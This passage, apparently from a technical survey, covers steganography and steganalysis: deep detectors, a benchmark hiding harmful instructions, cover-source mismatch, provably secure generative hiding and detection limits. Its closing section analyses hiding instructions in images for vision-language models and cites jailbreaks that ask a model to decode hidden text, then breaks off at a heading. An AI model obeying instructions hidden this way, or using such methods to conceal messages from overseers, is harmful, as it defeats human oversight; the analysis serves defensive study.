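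The spatial rich model did far better. Combined with a support vector machine, it correctly classified 99.0 per cent of images for HiNet, 99.9 per cent for DeepMIH, 99.96 per cent for PRIS and 80 per cent for Baluja's method.

HiNet nevertheless has a reputation for security, partly because of how designers test such methods. *StegGNN* (2026) proposes a new hiding network and tests it with StegExpose, a free program built on the older tests for LSB replacement. StegExpose has an AUC of 0.56 on StegGNN's images and 0.51 in the published figures for HiNet, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. These results show that the networks do not simply overwrite last digits, which was already expected.

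### Networks built to detect small changes

A network designed to recognise objects is a poor starting point for steganalysis, because it learns to respond to shapes and colours and to ignore the small disturbances that hidden data leaves in an image. Researchers building detectors therefore changed the usual design in several ways.

XuNet (2016) begins with a fixed high-pass filter that leaves a residual, much as the rich models do. YeNet (2017) starts with the filters of the spatial rich model, but training can adjust them. It also truncates large values so that a strong edge doesn't mask a change of one step. Yedroudj-Net (2018) combines a similar set of filters with truncation and a step that keeps values on a common scale. SRNet instead learns its first filters from the data. Wu and Wang call SRNet a milestone for uniting feature extraction and the final decision in one trained network.

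Designers also delay *pooling*, in which a network replaces small squares of values with their averages to reduce computation. Pooling does little harm in object recognition, but if Alice's changes leave residuals of +1, −1, +1 and −1 in one square, their average is 0 and the trace disappears. SRNet has no pooling in its first seven layers. It averages over larger areas only after its filters have turned the traces into values that don't cancel.

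Training batches can also pair each cover with its own stego version. Both show the same scene, so the network can tell them apart only by the hidden message. If the pictures were unrelated, it might wrongly learn that foliage indicates a hidden message. Small payloads may still be too faint to learn from directly, so training often starts with larger payloads and reduces them in stages.

Two contests named ALASKA tested detectors on much more varied pictures than those in BOSSbase. The second took place in 2020, and the ALASKA collection contains about 80,000 photographs from 479 sensors, processed in many ways. *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* reports that deep networks performed extremely well, with quite low false-alarm rates. A leading approach after these contests retrains EfficientNet, a network already trained to recognise objects, on covers and stego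 images. The network's first layer normally halves the size of the picture, but Giboulot, Bas and colleagues switched this off to keep the fine detail.

In the 2026 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, the strongest detectors were older designs, StegNet (2019) and SiaStegNet (2021). StegNet summarises its filtered maps by how they vary together instead of by their averages. SiaStegNet passes two parts of the picture through identical networks and compares the results, since both parts of an unaltered picture should contain similar noise.

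### Learned detectors for sound

Much of the work on sound concerns compressed speech, such as internet calls, where Alice can hide bits in the codes that describe each short stretch of the voice. *Hierarchical Graph Neural Network for Compressed Speech Steganalysis* (2025) describes a network that represents a speech clip as a graph, in which linked points exchange information. Its test used recordings from a 113-hour collection of English and Chinese speech, with embedding rates from 20 to 100 per cent. Even 20 per cent is high for someone sending only a short instruction.

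People cannot reliably detect hidden speech by ear. In a test of the speech-hiding network *WavInWav*, volunteers had to say which of two recordings matched a third. Their 400 answers were right 50.75 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

### A benchmark with harmful payloads

Earlier benchmarks hid random bits, which show how much of a message arrives but not whether it is still usable. Sun and colleagues built SADBench around misuse instead. They hid hateful memes with seven methods and harmful written instructions with five, then tested eight detectors on the results. The covers came from two collections: a sample of 7,200 photographs from the second ALASKA contest, and DIV2K, a set of high-quality pictures. (For text, the choice of payload matters less than it may seem, because if Alice encrypts her instruction first, the network has to hide random-looking bits again.)

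The table gives results for the ALASKA photographs. For hidden pictures, "recovery" is the PSNR between the original and the recovered secret. For text, it is the share of instructions recovered without error. The last two columns give F1 scores for the spatial rich model with an ensemble classifier and for SiaStegNet.

| Method | Payload | Stego PSNR | Recovery | Rich model | SiaStegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
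| Baluja | Picture | 32.6 dB | 33.9 dB | 0.764 | 0.981 |
| UDH | Picture | 36.1 dB | 31.2 dB | 0.892 | 1.000 |
| StegFormer | Picture | 42.0 dB | 43.2 dB | 0.589 | 0.996 |
| HiNet | Picture | 34.9 dB | 42.0 dB | 0.848 | 1.000 |
| DeepMIH | Picture | 44.1 dB | 47.8 dB | 0.588 | 0.999 |
| PRIS | Picture | 30.8 dB | 30.3 dB | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| CRoSS | Picture | 19.9 dB | 19.4 dB | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| CLPSTNet | Text | 41.6 dB | 0.983 | 0.509 | 0.981 |
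| FNNS | Text | 35.6 dB | 0.927 | 0.658 | 0.983 |
| SteganoGAN | Text | 40.2 dB | 0.791 | 0.567 | 0.883 |
| HiDDeN | Text | 33.0 dB | 0 | 0.516 | 0.998 |
| RoSteALS | Text | 27.7 dB | 0 | 0.657 | 0.999 |

CRoSS does badly on appearance because it generates a new picture with a diffusion model instead of altering the cover.

HiDDeN delivered no instructions intact and got about 22 per cent of the bits wrong. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its being designed for short messages. That fits the original results, where HiDDeN worked well with 52 bits per small block. A version that split long texts across many blocks might do better. CLPSTNet made almost no bit errors, and on DIV2K it still delivered 92 per cent of the instructions exactly.

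SiaStegNet detected nearly all the stego images, including those closest to their covers, and had some trouble only with SteganoGAN's. StegNet did about as well as SiaStegNet. A high PSNR is therefore very weak evidence that Alice is safe from a detector trained on her method.

The weaker detectors' results are harder to interpret. The rich model scored 0.588 on DeepMIH, less than a program that flags every image would get, while Mallet and Bas reached 99.9 per cent with similar features. They used different photographs and a different classifier, and it's unclear which difference matters. The network that Sun and colleagues call SRNet evidently learned nothing from the DeepMIH images, since it was right 50.1 per cent of the time, while SiaStegNet was right 99.9 per cent of the time on the same images.

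Designers of hiding methods often present a detector score near 50 per cent as evidence of security. *Breaking the Resolution Barrier* (2026) trains SRNet on growing numbers of leaked pairs and reports that its accuracy stays close to 50 per cent. This may mean the images are hard to detect, or that SRNet did not train properly on them. The result would be more convincing if people trying to break the method also got it.

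Computing time favours the warden. DeepMIH took 153 hours to train, although Alice could train CLPSTNet in 0.7 hours. Every detector trained in half an hour or less, and most then needed about 1.4 milliseconds per picture. That is fast enough for a mail filter, provided the detector has the right training examples.

### Three social networks

Sun and colleagues also uploaded pictures to X, Instagram and Facebook, downloaded them again and tried to recover the secrets. They tested only DeepMIH, with harmless hidden pictures and ten images per platform. X and Instagram applied no additional compression in this test, and the secrets survived. Facebook compressed the pictures more strongly, which destroyed the secrets. Those recovered from Facebook had a PSNR of 9.8 decibels, meaning that pixel values were typically off by more than 80 on a scale of 0 to 255.

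They then retrained DeepMIH with a simulation of Facebook's processing between its two halves, as HiDDeN does with JPEG. This raised the PSNR to 20.9 decibels, or a typical error of about 23 steps. A viewer may recognise a picture of this quality, but a written instruction is readable only if almost every bit is recovered correctly. In separate laboratory tests without such retraining, none of the instructions hidden by the five text methods survived resizing or JPEG compression intact.

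Thirty uploads are too few to generalize about how these platforms process pictures, and the platforms can change their processing at any time. But the uploads do show that Alice can't rely on a platform to leave her pictures unchanged, nor can the warden rely on it to destroy her message.

### New covers and unseen methods

The detectors with near-perfect scores in the table were tested on the same hiding method and collection of photographs they had trained on. Sun and colleagues changed the method and the collection one at a time.

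SiaStegNet scored 0.98 on CLPSTNet when it trained and tested on DIV2K. The same trained detector scored 0.03 on CLPSTNet images made from the ALASKA photographs. On a test set that is half stego, this means it caught at most about 3 per cent of the stego images. StegNet fell from 0.99 to 0.18. When StegNet trained on the ALASKA photographs instead, its score on Baluja's method fell from 0.99 on ALASKA to 0.03 on DIV2K. But PRIS and CRoSS leave such strong traces that most of the networks recognised them in either collection.

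Changing the hiding method lowered scores at least as much. SiaStegNet trained on HiDDeN scored 0.98 on HiDDeN, 0.03 on CLPSTNet, and 0.00 on FNNS, RoSteALS and SteganoGAN. StegNet trained on StegFormer scored 0.01 on CRoSS, although CRoSS alters the picture so much that every network finds it almost perfectly after training on it. Some methods are similar enough that a detector trained on one can find another. XuNet trained on CRoSS scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on UDH, HiNet and PRIS. But detectors trained on hidden pictures and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, had average scores of only 0.10 to 0.30.

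An F1 near zero means that the detector classifies nearly every stego image as a cover. It might still give stego images slightly higher scores than covers, in which case a lower threshold would recover some of the lost performance. But the warden lacks the examples from the new situation that he needs to choose that threshold.

The hiding networks adapted better to new covers. CLPSTNet delivered 98 per cent of its instructions exactly when trained on ALASKA photographs and tested on DIV2K covers, and 86 per cent when trained on DIV2K and tested on ALASKA. A new set of instructions was harder to handle, and CLPSTNet delivered only 38 per cent of them exactly and FNNS 49 per cent. Alice can check before sending whether her message will be recovered, but the warden has no comparable way to check what he missed.

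### Why unfamiliar covers mislead a detector

Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024), in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, define a *cover source* as the whole process that produces a picture, including the camera, its settings and every processing step in order. They define cover-source mismatch, which was already a problem for SPAM, as a difference between the sources used for training and testing. They treat a difference in the hiding method or payload as a separate problem, stego-scheme mismatch.

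This happens because each program that processes pictures leaves its own pattern in the noise. When three programs developed pictures with the same kind of artificial noise, the correlation between two JPEG coefficients almost reversed from one program to another. Hiding a message changes these patterns much less than switching software does.

Suppose 10 per cent of neighbouring pixels in flat areas differ in the warden's training covers and 12 per cent in his stego images, so he sets the threshold at 11. If a new camera produces 15 per cent, he flags every innocent picture from it. If another produces 5 per cent, a hidden message raises the figure to 7 and he misses the message. A detector trained on each camera's own pictures may easily detect messages in them.

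Object recognition suffers less from such shifts, because a cat looks much the same after sharpening. In steganalysis, Mallet and colleagues cite an experiment in which a change of camera raised the error from 15 per cent to the level of random guessing. In the 2010 HUGO contest, the organisers included test pictures from a camera absent from the training set, and every competitor did much worse on them. Those pictures had also gone through JPEG compression twice, so the camera was not the only difference.

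Giboulot and colleagues tested whether deep networks had solved the problem, as the ALASKA results seemed to suggest. They hid messages with J-UNIWARD at 0.3 bits per coefficient and trained EfficientNet on one source at a time. The table shows the detection error in per cent for photographs of the same scenes, taken with one Canon camera at one sensitivity setting, so only the processing differed. Three of the sources use different colour interpolation methods (Amaze, bilinear and PPG), and the fourth applies strong noise removal.

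| Trained on | Tested on Amaze | Bilinear | PPG | Strong noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amaze | 16.8 | 34.2 | 28.5 | 13.2 |
| Bilinear | 50.0 | 0.1 | 49.5 | 34.3 |
| PPG | 47.7 | 30.1 | 1.5 | 38.2 |
| Strong noise removal | 49.9 | 5.7 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Mixture of all sources | 22.8 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 |

A detector that makes one mistake in a thousand on pictures from the source it was trained on can therefore do no better than chance on other pictures from the same camera. The effect also depends on which pictures are used for training. When trained on noise-free pictures, the detector did fairly well on bilinear ones, but when trained on bilinear pictures, it had an error of 34 per cent on noise-free ones.

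Other differences mattered less but were still serious. With identical processing, a detector trained on images from a Nikon camera had an error of 1.6 per cent on that camera's images and 44 per cent on the Canon's. A detector trained on the Canon's images had an error of 16.8 per cent on them. Changing only the sensitivity of a Leica camera raised the error by up to 10 percentage points. Training on smooth scenes and testing on textured ones raised it by about 12 points, even with the same camera and processing.

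### How far the mismatch can be repaired

The simplest remedy is to train on pictures from many sources. In the table, the detector trained on the mixture comes close to the matched detector almost everywhere, even though the mixture contained no more pictures in total than each single source. Rich models needed far more examples to benefit from mixing sources, so deep networks are a real improvement here. But every source in the test was also in the mixture, and a warden who inspects pictures from the internet can't collect every combination of camera, app and setting.

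An analyst can instead keep several specialised detectors and use the one trained on pictures most like the one being inspected. This works if the training pictures are similar enough, but even a small error in estimating the JPEG quality can spoil the result.

*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, TADA, for building a training set that matches the suspect's pictures. It uses unprocessed photographs and some 500 pictures from the suspect, and the warden doesn't need to know which of the suspect's pictures contain messages. TADA searches for a small filter that gives the photographs the same noise patterns as the suspect's pictures, comparing them mainly in areas where the hiding method would change little. A penalty discourages filters that produce unnatural pictures. The warden then hides messages in the filtered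 photographs and trains an ordinary detector on them.

Abecidan and colleagues tried it on photographs from three Flickr users, without knowing how the users had edited them. Training on a user's own pictures gave errors of 1 to 3 per cent, and the table shows how many percentage points each training set added to that.

| Training set | Sony user | Nikon user | Canon user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed photographs with matching JPEG step sizes | 37 | 30 | 45 |
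| Mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Detector chosen separately for each picture | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| TADA, with messages in half of the suspect's pictures | 8 | 7 | 26 |

TADA is the most consistent of these, though a good match in the existing collection beat it for the Nikon user. For the Canon user, it still left an error of about 27 per cent. The conditions also helped the warden, because he knew the hiding method and the payload, which was large at 1 bit per non-zero coefficient, and because all of a user's pictures had the same processing. One small filter can't reproduce resizing or strongly non-linear edits. TADA also has almost no data to use when a suspect sends only a single picture.

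None of this helps against an unknown hiding method. Training on many methods at once covers unknown methods that resemble a known one, and running several detectors side by side can do the same but takes more computation. A *one-class detector* trains on covers alone and flags anything unusual, so it needs no examples of the hiding method. But it depends even more heavily on knowing the source, because an unfamiliar camera usually changes the noise more than a message does. On pictures from the open internet, most of its alarms would probably come from new phones and photo filters. It has a better chance where the warden controls the source, for example if a company inspects scans that all come from its own machines.

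## Limits that hold for every detector of hidden bits

The detectors described so far mostly fail because they lack examples from the right camera or the right hiding method. Now suppose that the warden knows everything except the key. For every possible file *x*, he knows the probability P<sub>C</sub>(*x*) that it turns up as an innocent cover and the probability P<sub>S</sub>(*x*) that it turns up as a stego object. He will still make mistakes if the two distributions overlap, and Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, built a definition of security on this. He measures how far apart the distributions are by their *relative entropy*,

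D = Σ P<sub>C</sub>(*x*) ln (P<sub>C</sub>(*x*) / P<sub>S</sub>(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible files. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A hiding method is *perfectly secure* if D is zero, which means that stego objects have exactly the same distribution as covers.

For example, suppose that some pattern in the noise occurs in 50 per cent of covers and 60 per cent of stego objects, and that they differ in no other way. Then

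D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02 nats.

The warden's best option is to flag every file with the pattern. He then flags half of the covers and misses 40 per cent of the stego objects, so his detection error is 0.45.

No detector can do noticeably better at this relative entropy. Whatever it computes, it ends up sorting files into those it flags and those it doesn't. If *A* is the set of files it flags, the false-alarm rate is P<sub>C</sub>(*A*) and the missed-detection rate is 1 − P<sub>S</sub>(*A*), so their average is

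½ (1 − (P<sub>S</sub>(*A*) − P<sub>C</sub>(*A*))).

The largest difference P<sub>S</sub>(*A*) − P<sub>C</sub>(*A*) over all sets *A* is the *total variation distance*. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(D/2). For D = 0.02 this bound is 0.1, so the detection error is at least ½ (1 − 0.1) = 0.45, however large the network or fast the computer.

The limit is stricter for a warden who has to avoid false alarms. Classifying each file as yes or no can't increase the relative entropy, so the relative entropy between his flagging rates for covers and stego objects is also at most 0.02 nats. If he never flags a cover, he misses at least e<sup>−0.02</sup>, or about 98 per cent, of stego objects. If he flags 1 per cent of covers, he catches at most about 4.4 per cent of stego objects.

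But relative entropy adds up over independent files. If Alice sends 100 pictures at 0.02 nats each, the total is 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how well the warden can detect her. In the example, he would expect the pattern in about 50 of 100 pictures from an innocent sender and 60 of Alice's, each give or take 5. With a threshold of 55, his detection error falls to about 0.16. Alice can safely send any number of pictures only if the relative entropy is zero.

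### Provably secure hiding

Alice can hide a message by choosing among innocent covers instead of altering one. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn analysed a method that needs only a source of covers, such as a camera, and a function that uses the secret key to turn each photograph into a 0 or a 1. To send a 1, Alice takes photographs until the function gives 1, then sends that photograph. Bob applies the same function to what he receives. The function also takes a counter as input, so the same photograph can give a different bit later.

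Alice doesn't alter her photographs, and if the function's results were truly random, the ones she sends would have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones. In practice the function is *pseudorandom*, which means that nobody without the key can tell its results from coin tosses in a reasonable time. A warden who could tell Alice's photographs from ordinary ones could therefore also break the function. The proof holds even if he chooses the hidden messages himself. Unlike Cachin's limits, which apply even to a warden with unlimited computing power, this one applies only if the warden's computing power is limited, as any real warden's is.

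The method is very slow. Alice has to take about 640 photographs and send 320 of them to convey her 320-bit instruction. She could put ten bits into each, but would then have to take about 1,024 photographs for every one she sends. To fit the whole instruction into one photograph, she would need about 2<sup>320</sup> attempts.

In a longer version from 2009, Hopper and colleagues showed that secure steganography is possible if and only if two conditions hold. Functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse must exist, as most cryptographers believe they do, and Alice must be able to draw samples from the distribution of innocent covers. The 2002 paper calls the source of these samples the weakest point of all its constructions, because the proof assumes that Alice can draw again from the same starting point, independently of her first attempt. A person who writes the same email twice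 remembers the first version, so the second may depend on it, and a warden might notice the effect.

### Steering a generative model

Alice can sample from a generative model as often as she likes. The model produces text one word or piece of a word at a time, and some models produce pictures and sound one value at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible continuation and picks one at random. Alice instead makes this choice with the bits of her encrypted message, which also look random.

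*Breaking the Generative Steganography Trilemma* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. After "I want to eat", a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "here" and 0.25 each to "later" and "now". Alice and Bob agree that "here" stands for 0, "later" for 11 and "now" for 10. If the next bits of Alice's message are 10, she writes "now". Random bits begin with 0 half the time, and with 10 and 11 a quarter of the time each, so each word appears with the probability the model assigned it.

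This is exact only if every probability is a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. If the three words had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same scheme would produce them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The relative entropy would be 0.07 nats for one word and about 7 nats for 100 such words.

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, remove the error with a *coupling*. This is a table of joint probabilities whose rows add up to the probabilities of the message and whose columns add up to those of the cover. Here is one for a single encrypted bit:

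| | Word A | Word B | Word C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

To send a 0, Alice always writes A. To send a 1, she writes A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.2. Both bits are equally likely, so A appears with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6, exactly as it should. If Bob sees B or C, he knows the bit is 1. If he sees A, a 0 is five times as likely as a 1, so Alice keeps encoding the same bit in the words that follow until he can be sure. On average, the first word gives him 0.61 bits of information.

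Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it follows such a table. Many tables fit the same totals. One with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 in both rows would be just as secure, but Bob would learn nothing from it. The most informative table, called the *minimum entropy coupling*, is the one with the lowest entropy, which roughly means that it concentrates the probability in as few cells as possible. Finding it exactly takes too long for large tables, but fast approximations come within one bit of the lowest entropy. Alice loses some capacity by using an approximation, but the method stays perfectly secure because the totals are still exact.

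Their program, iMEC, splits the message into blocks of 10 to 20 bits and at each step works on the block that Bob is least sure about. They tested it with the language model GPT-2, the speech model WaveRNN and a model that generates 32-by-32-pixel pictures. In every case, the measured relative entropy was no larger than the computer's rounding error, and Bob misread fewer than one bit in a million.

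They write that 30 seconds of speech could carry 225 kilobytes. This must be a mistake, since WaveRNN produces only 0.35 bits of randomness per sample, or at most about 31 kilobytes in 30 seconds at 24,000 samples a second. They probably meant kilobits. Even at that rate, Alice's instruction would fit into about a twentieth of a second of speech.

Later work mostly tries to make this faster. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) considers iMEC too slow to use with a language model's whole vocabulary, and *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) notes that the loss of up to one bit can recur at every step. Wang and colleagues list SparSamp, a 2025 method for text, images and sound whose computation per step doesn't grow with the vocabulary. They present their own method, ANStega, as equally fast and slightly closer to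 the maximum capacity, and implement it for text and images.

### Diffusion models and watermarks

Most current image generators are *diffusion models*, which turn a grid of random numbers into a picture in many small steps rather than producing it value by value. If these steps involve no further randomness, Bob can run them backwards to recover the starting numbers approximately. Alice can therefore hide her bits in the starting numbers, for instance by making a number positive for 1 and negative for 0. The starting numbers normally follow a bell curve centred on zero. Encrypted bits are equally often 0 and 1, so they leave this curve unchanged as long as Alice picks the size of each number at random in the usual way.

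Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography*, prove that if the process is exactly reversible, the relative entropy between ordinary and stego pictures equals that between their starting numbers. Alice's picture is then exactly as safe as her numbers. But to help Bob, she might choose numbers that don't follow the standard bell curve. A value of 0.02 can easily turn negative when he runs the model backwards, so she might avoid everything within 0.1 of zero. About 8 per cent of values from a standard bell curve fall in that range, so in a grid of 16,384 numbers the warden would expect about 1,300 of them and find far fewer.

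Zhu and colleagues built a detector that runs the generation process backwards on a suspect picture and computes statistics of the recovered numbers, such as their variance and kurtosis. It works without the settings Alice used to generate the picture, and it beat conventional detectors in all four of their test scenarios. They also argue that adjusting a given encoding scheme to reduce Bob's errors always makes the message easier to detect. Alice can avoid this trade-off by adding an error-correcting code before she encrypts. The numbers then keep their normal distribution, but her message has to be shorter.

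Watermarks can also be placed in the starting numbers, as Gaussian Shading does to protect copyright. If a company wrote the same encrypted mark into every picture, each picture would look normal on its own, but the starting numbers of any two would share the same pattern of positives and negatives. A *pseudorandom code* avoids this repetition. It is an error-correcting code that produces a different string of bits each time, and the strings look random without the key.

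In one design, the key is a secret list of groups of positions, and every string has an even number of 1s in each group. Suppose the key lists 1,000 groups of three positions. If one bit in ten flips while the company recovers the numbers from a picture, about 756 groups will still have an even number of 1s. An unmarked picture would have 500, give or take 16, so the company can recognise its mark with near certainty. Anyone without the key has to find the groups first. Practical codes use groups larger than three, because a computer could find groups of three by trial. If the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no statistical test can find such a watermark without the key, even in a large collection of pictures.

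### What the proofs take for granted

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical steganalysis may have little value in Cachin's model, but the model makes several assumptions that are hard to meet in practice.

One assumption is that Alice samples exactly. Many schemes use *arithmetic coding*, which treats the message as a long binary fraction and gives each word a slice of the number line as wide as its probability. Computers store these slices with limited precision. If a program uses 16 binary digits, its smallest slice is 1/65,536, so a word that should appear once in a million times either never appears or appears about 15 times as often as it should. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured the relative entropy of arithmetic coding and two other methods, Meteor and ADG, and found it many orders of magnitude above rounding error in most tests. Arithmetic coding and Meteor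 also got stuck in what looked like an endless loop in about 3 per cent of runs.

These tests measured distortion, and nobody in them caught a message. If the relative entropy were a millionth of a nat per word, the warden would have to collect 20,000 words before the total reached 0.02 nats, and he would also have to know the model's exact probabilities. A design mistake can be more serious than rounding. According to Wang and colleagues, a recent scheme called SA-ANS leaves detectable traces because it doesn't mix fresh pseudorandom bits into its choices.

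A security proof may also guarantee less than it seems to. *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018) shows that the relative entropy per element of a recording approaches zero as the recording gets longer. But the warden judges the whole recording, and by the same calculation the total relative entropy can be as high as 2 bits (1.39 nats) at any length. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the warden's detection error is at least about 0.08, though the method may be much safer than this bound shows.

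Besides a key, Alice and Bob must share the same model and preceding text. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) also assumes that both can see the model's full list of probabilities at every step. In many schemes, a small rounding difference between their computers can make Bob misread one word and lose everything after it. Most of the proofs also assume a passive warden. *Provably Secure Robust Image Steganography via Cross-Modal Error Correction* (2024) has Alice post a second stego object, a piece of text, alongside the picture to help Bob correct errors caused by social networks' damage to the picture.

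Outside the laboratory, the most important assumption is that generated content is normal. The proofs compare Alice's picture with other pictures from the same model. If she usually posts holiday photographs, the warden only needs to notice that this picture is synthetic, and he may do so without finding any hidden bits. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concede that even modern models struggle to imitate complicated distributions, and that what counts as normal changes over time. They add that these changes also make the warden's work harder. As more people post generated pictures, Alice's will attract less attention.

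### The square root law

If Alice alters a photograph instead, she doesn't know the exact distribution of covers, so her changes leave some trace. The amount she can safely hide then depends on the size of the picture.

Suppose the warden counts a pattern that each pixel shows with a probability of one half. In *n* pixels he expects to find it *n*/2 times, give or take ½√*n* by chance. If each of Alice's changes adds one to the count, she is fairly safe as long as she makes far fewer than √*n* changes. With four times as many pixels, the chance variation doubles, so she can make twice as many changes at the same risk. This is the *square root law*, which Ker and colleagues put forward in 2008. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) describes the same case, in which four times the cover holds twice the payload, so the safe embedding rate halves.

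In Alice's image of 1,048,576 pixels, this count has a standard deviation of 512. Plain LSB replacement hides her instruction with about 160 changes, which shifts the count by 0.3 standard deviations and leaves the warden with a detection error of 0.44. Matrix embedding needs at most 22 changes, which raises the error to 0.49. A real warden can combine many statistics, but he doesn't know how often each pattern would appear in a given photograph without a message.

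The safe number of bits grows slightly faster than the safe number of changes, because a larger image gives Alice more places to choose from, and her choice of places conveys information. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives the safe message length as proportional to √*n* log *n*. An image of 2048 by 2048 pixels can therefore safely hold 2.2 times as many bits as Alice's image.

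The law is only a rough guide to real pictures. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a uniform cover is much less secure than a textured one of the same size. The law also depends on how Alice hides her message, and *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt". If she knows the exact statistics of her covers, she can choose changes that preserve them, and the safe payload grows in proportion to the size of the cover. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2008) calculates how much she can hide in that case. For the same reason, the law does not apply to generated covers, where each additional word can carry as much as the one before.

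For altered photographs, the law allows a comparison between Alice's instruction and the payloads in published tests. The smallest payload in Wu and Wang's tests of cost functions was 0.1 bits per pixel in images of 256 by 256 pixels, or 6,554 bits. Alice's image has 16 times as many pixels, so a payload about four times as large, some 26,000 bits, would carry the same risk. Her instruction is about one-eightieth of that size. The detector's error in those tests was between 0.26 and 0.36. If its evidence shrinks in proportion to the number of changes, its error on Alice's picture would be above 0.49.

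The same reasoning applies to a series of pictures. The warden's evidence grows with the square root of the number of pictures, so he would need more than 6,000 like Alice's to get as much evidence as he gets from one in Wu and Wang's tests. He would also need a detector with no cover-source mismatch, because the error from a mismatch doesn't average out over many pictures.

### Rare messages and false alarms

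Even an excellent detector has trouble in a mail filter, because hidden messages are rare. Suppose that one picture in 100,000 carries a message, and that the detector catches 99 per cent of stego images and flags 1 per cent of covers. Its detection error is 0.01. Among 10 million pictures, 100 carry a message, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also flags 99,999 innocent pictures. The share of alarms that are true is

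99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Some of the true alarms may also turn out to be harmless watermarks.

An alarm multiplies the odds of a hidden message by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. This raises the odds from 1:99,999 to about 1:1,010. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector can flag only about one cover in 100,000. The warden can reach that rate by raising the threshold, but he will then miss more messages.

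The operator of a filter also has to confirm by testing that its false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 before relying on that figure. Even if the detector raises no false alarms in the test, the operator needs about 300,000 covers (images with nothing hidden in them) to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is that low. The standard version of BOSSbase has 10,000 photographs and the ALASKA collection about 80,000, and neither is a sample of the pictures that pass through the operator's filter.

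A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Both detectors would flag 98 of the 100 stego images and only about 1,000 covers, so if an alarm required both, one in 11 would be true. But two detectors trained on similar pictures tend to be wrong about the same images.

For a well-hidden message, with a relative entropy of 0.02 nats, a warden who accepts a 1 per cent false-alarm rate finds at most four or five of the 100 stego images and still raises the same 100,000 false alarms.

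An alarm is much more likely to be true if the warden has other reasons for suspicion. If he seizes a computer on which half of the pictures carry a message, 99 per cent of the first detector's alarms are true.

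## Images that a vision-language model takes as instructions

In every method so far, Bob reads the message with a program and a key, which a vision-language model doesn't have. Alice's 320-bit instruction is almost impossible to detect, but it has no effect if the model can't read it.

### Whether a model can read last digits

Software often shrinks a picture before the model receives it. Suppose it turns 1024 by 1024 pixels into 256 by 256 by averaging squares of 4 by 4. If Alice has hidden a bit in every pixel by LSB replacement, the mean squared change is 0.5, so a typical change is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 grey levels. In an average of 16 pixels the ups and downs partly cancel, which divides this by √16 = 4:

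0.71 / 4 ≈ 0.18 grey levels.

The software then usually rounds to whole numbers. A shift from 154.20 to 154.38 disappears, while one from 154.40 to 154.58 turns 154 into 155. About one pixel in seven changes this way, but the new value depends on 16 bits at once, and nobody can recover the individual bits from it. Alice's short instruction changes far fewer pixels, only about ten of the 65,536 after rounding.

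Not every model shrinks pictures this much. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) infers from the models' answers that Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 process pictures at or near their original size, in patches of 14 by 14 pixels. GPT-4o appears to resize every picture to 512 by 512 pixels first, then use patches of 16 by 16. The last digits may well reach a model like Claude intact.

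They still have very little effect there. A colour patch of 14 by 14 pixels contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values. To compute each number in the patch's vector, the image encoder multiplies every value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose that all the weights have the same size *w* and differ only in sign. If each value moves up or down by one step at random, most of the products cancel, and the sum typically changes by √588 *w* ≈ 24*w*. An attacker who knows the weights can instead move each value in the direction that raises the sum, which then changes by 588*w*. That is about 24 times as much, for changes of the same size. (Real weights vary in size, which brings the factor down to about 19 if they follow a bell curve.)

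The difference grows if the attacker makes larger changes. Hu and colleagues let their attacks change each value by up to 8 steps, which could shift the sum by 4,704*w*. Full LSB replacement leaves half of the values unchanged and typically shifts the sum by 17*w*, about 270 times less.

Training on photographs and captions also does not reward a network for reading last digits. The values 154 and 156 carry the same bit and 155 carries the other, so the network would have to respond to whether a value is odd or even and ignore how bright it is. If Alice encrypted her message, the bits would look random even to a network that could read them.

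In some jailbreak papers, such as *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (2025), the user asks a model to decode text hidden in the last digits of an image's pixel values. The papers report that this works, but there seems to be no independent replication. An assistant that can run programs could instead use one to open the file and extract the digits exactly, but someone would have to ask it to.

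### A reported success rate of 24.3 per cent

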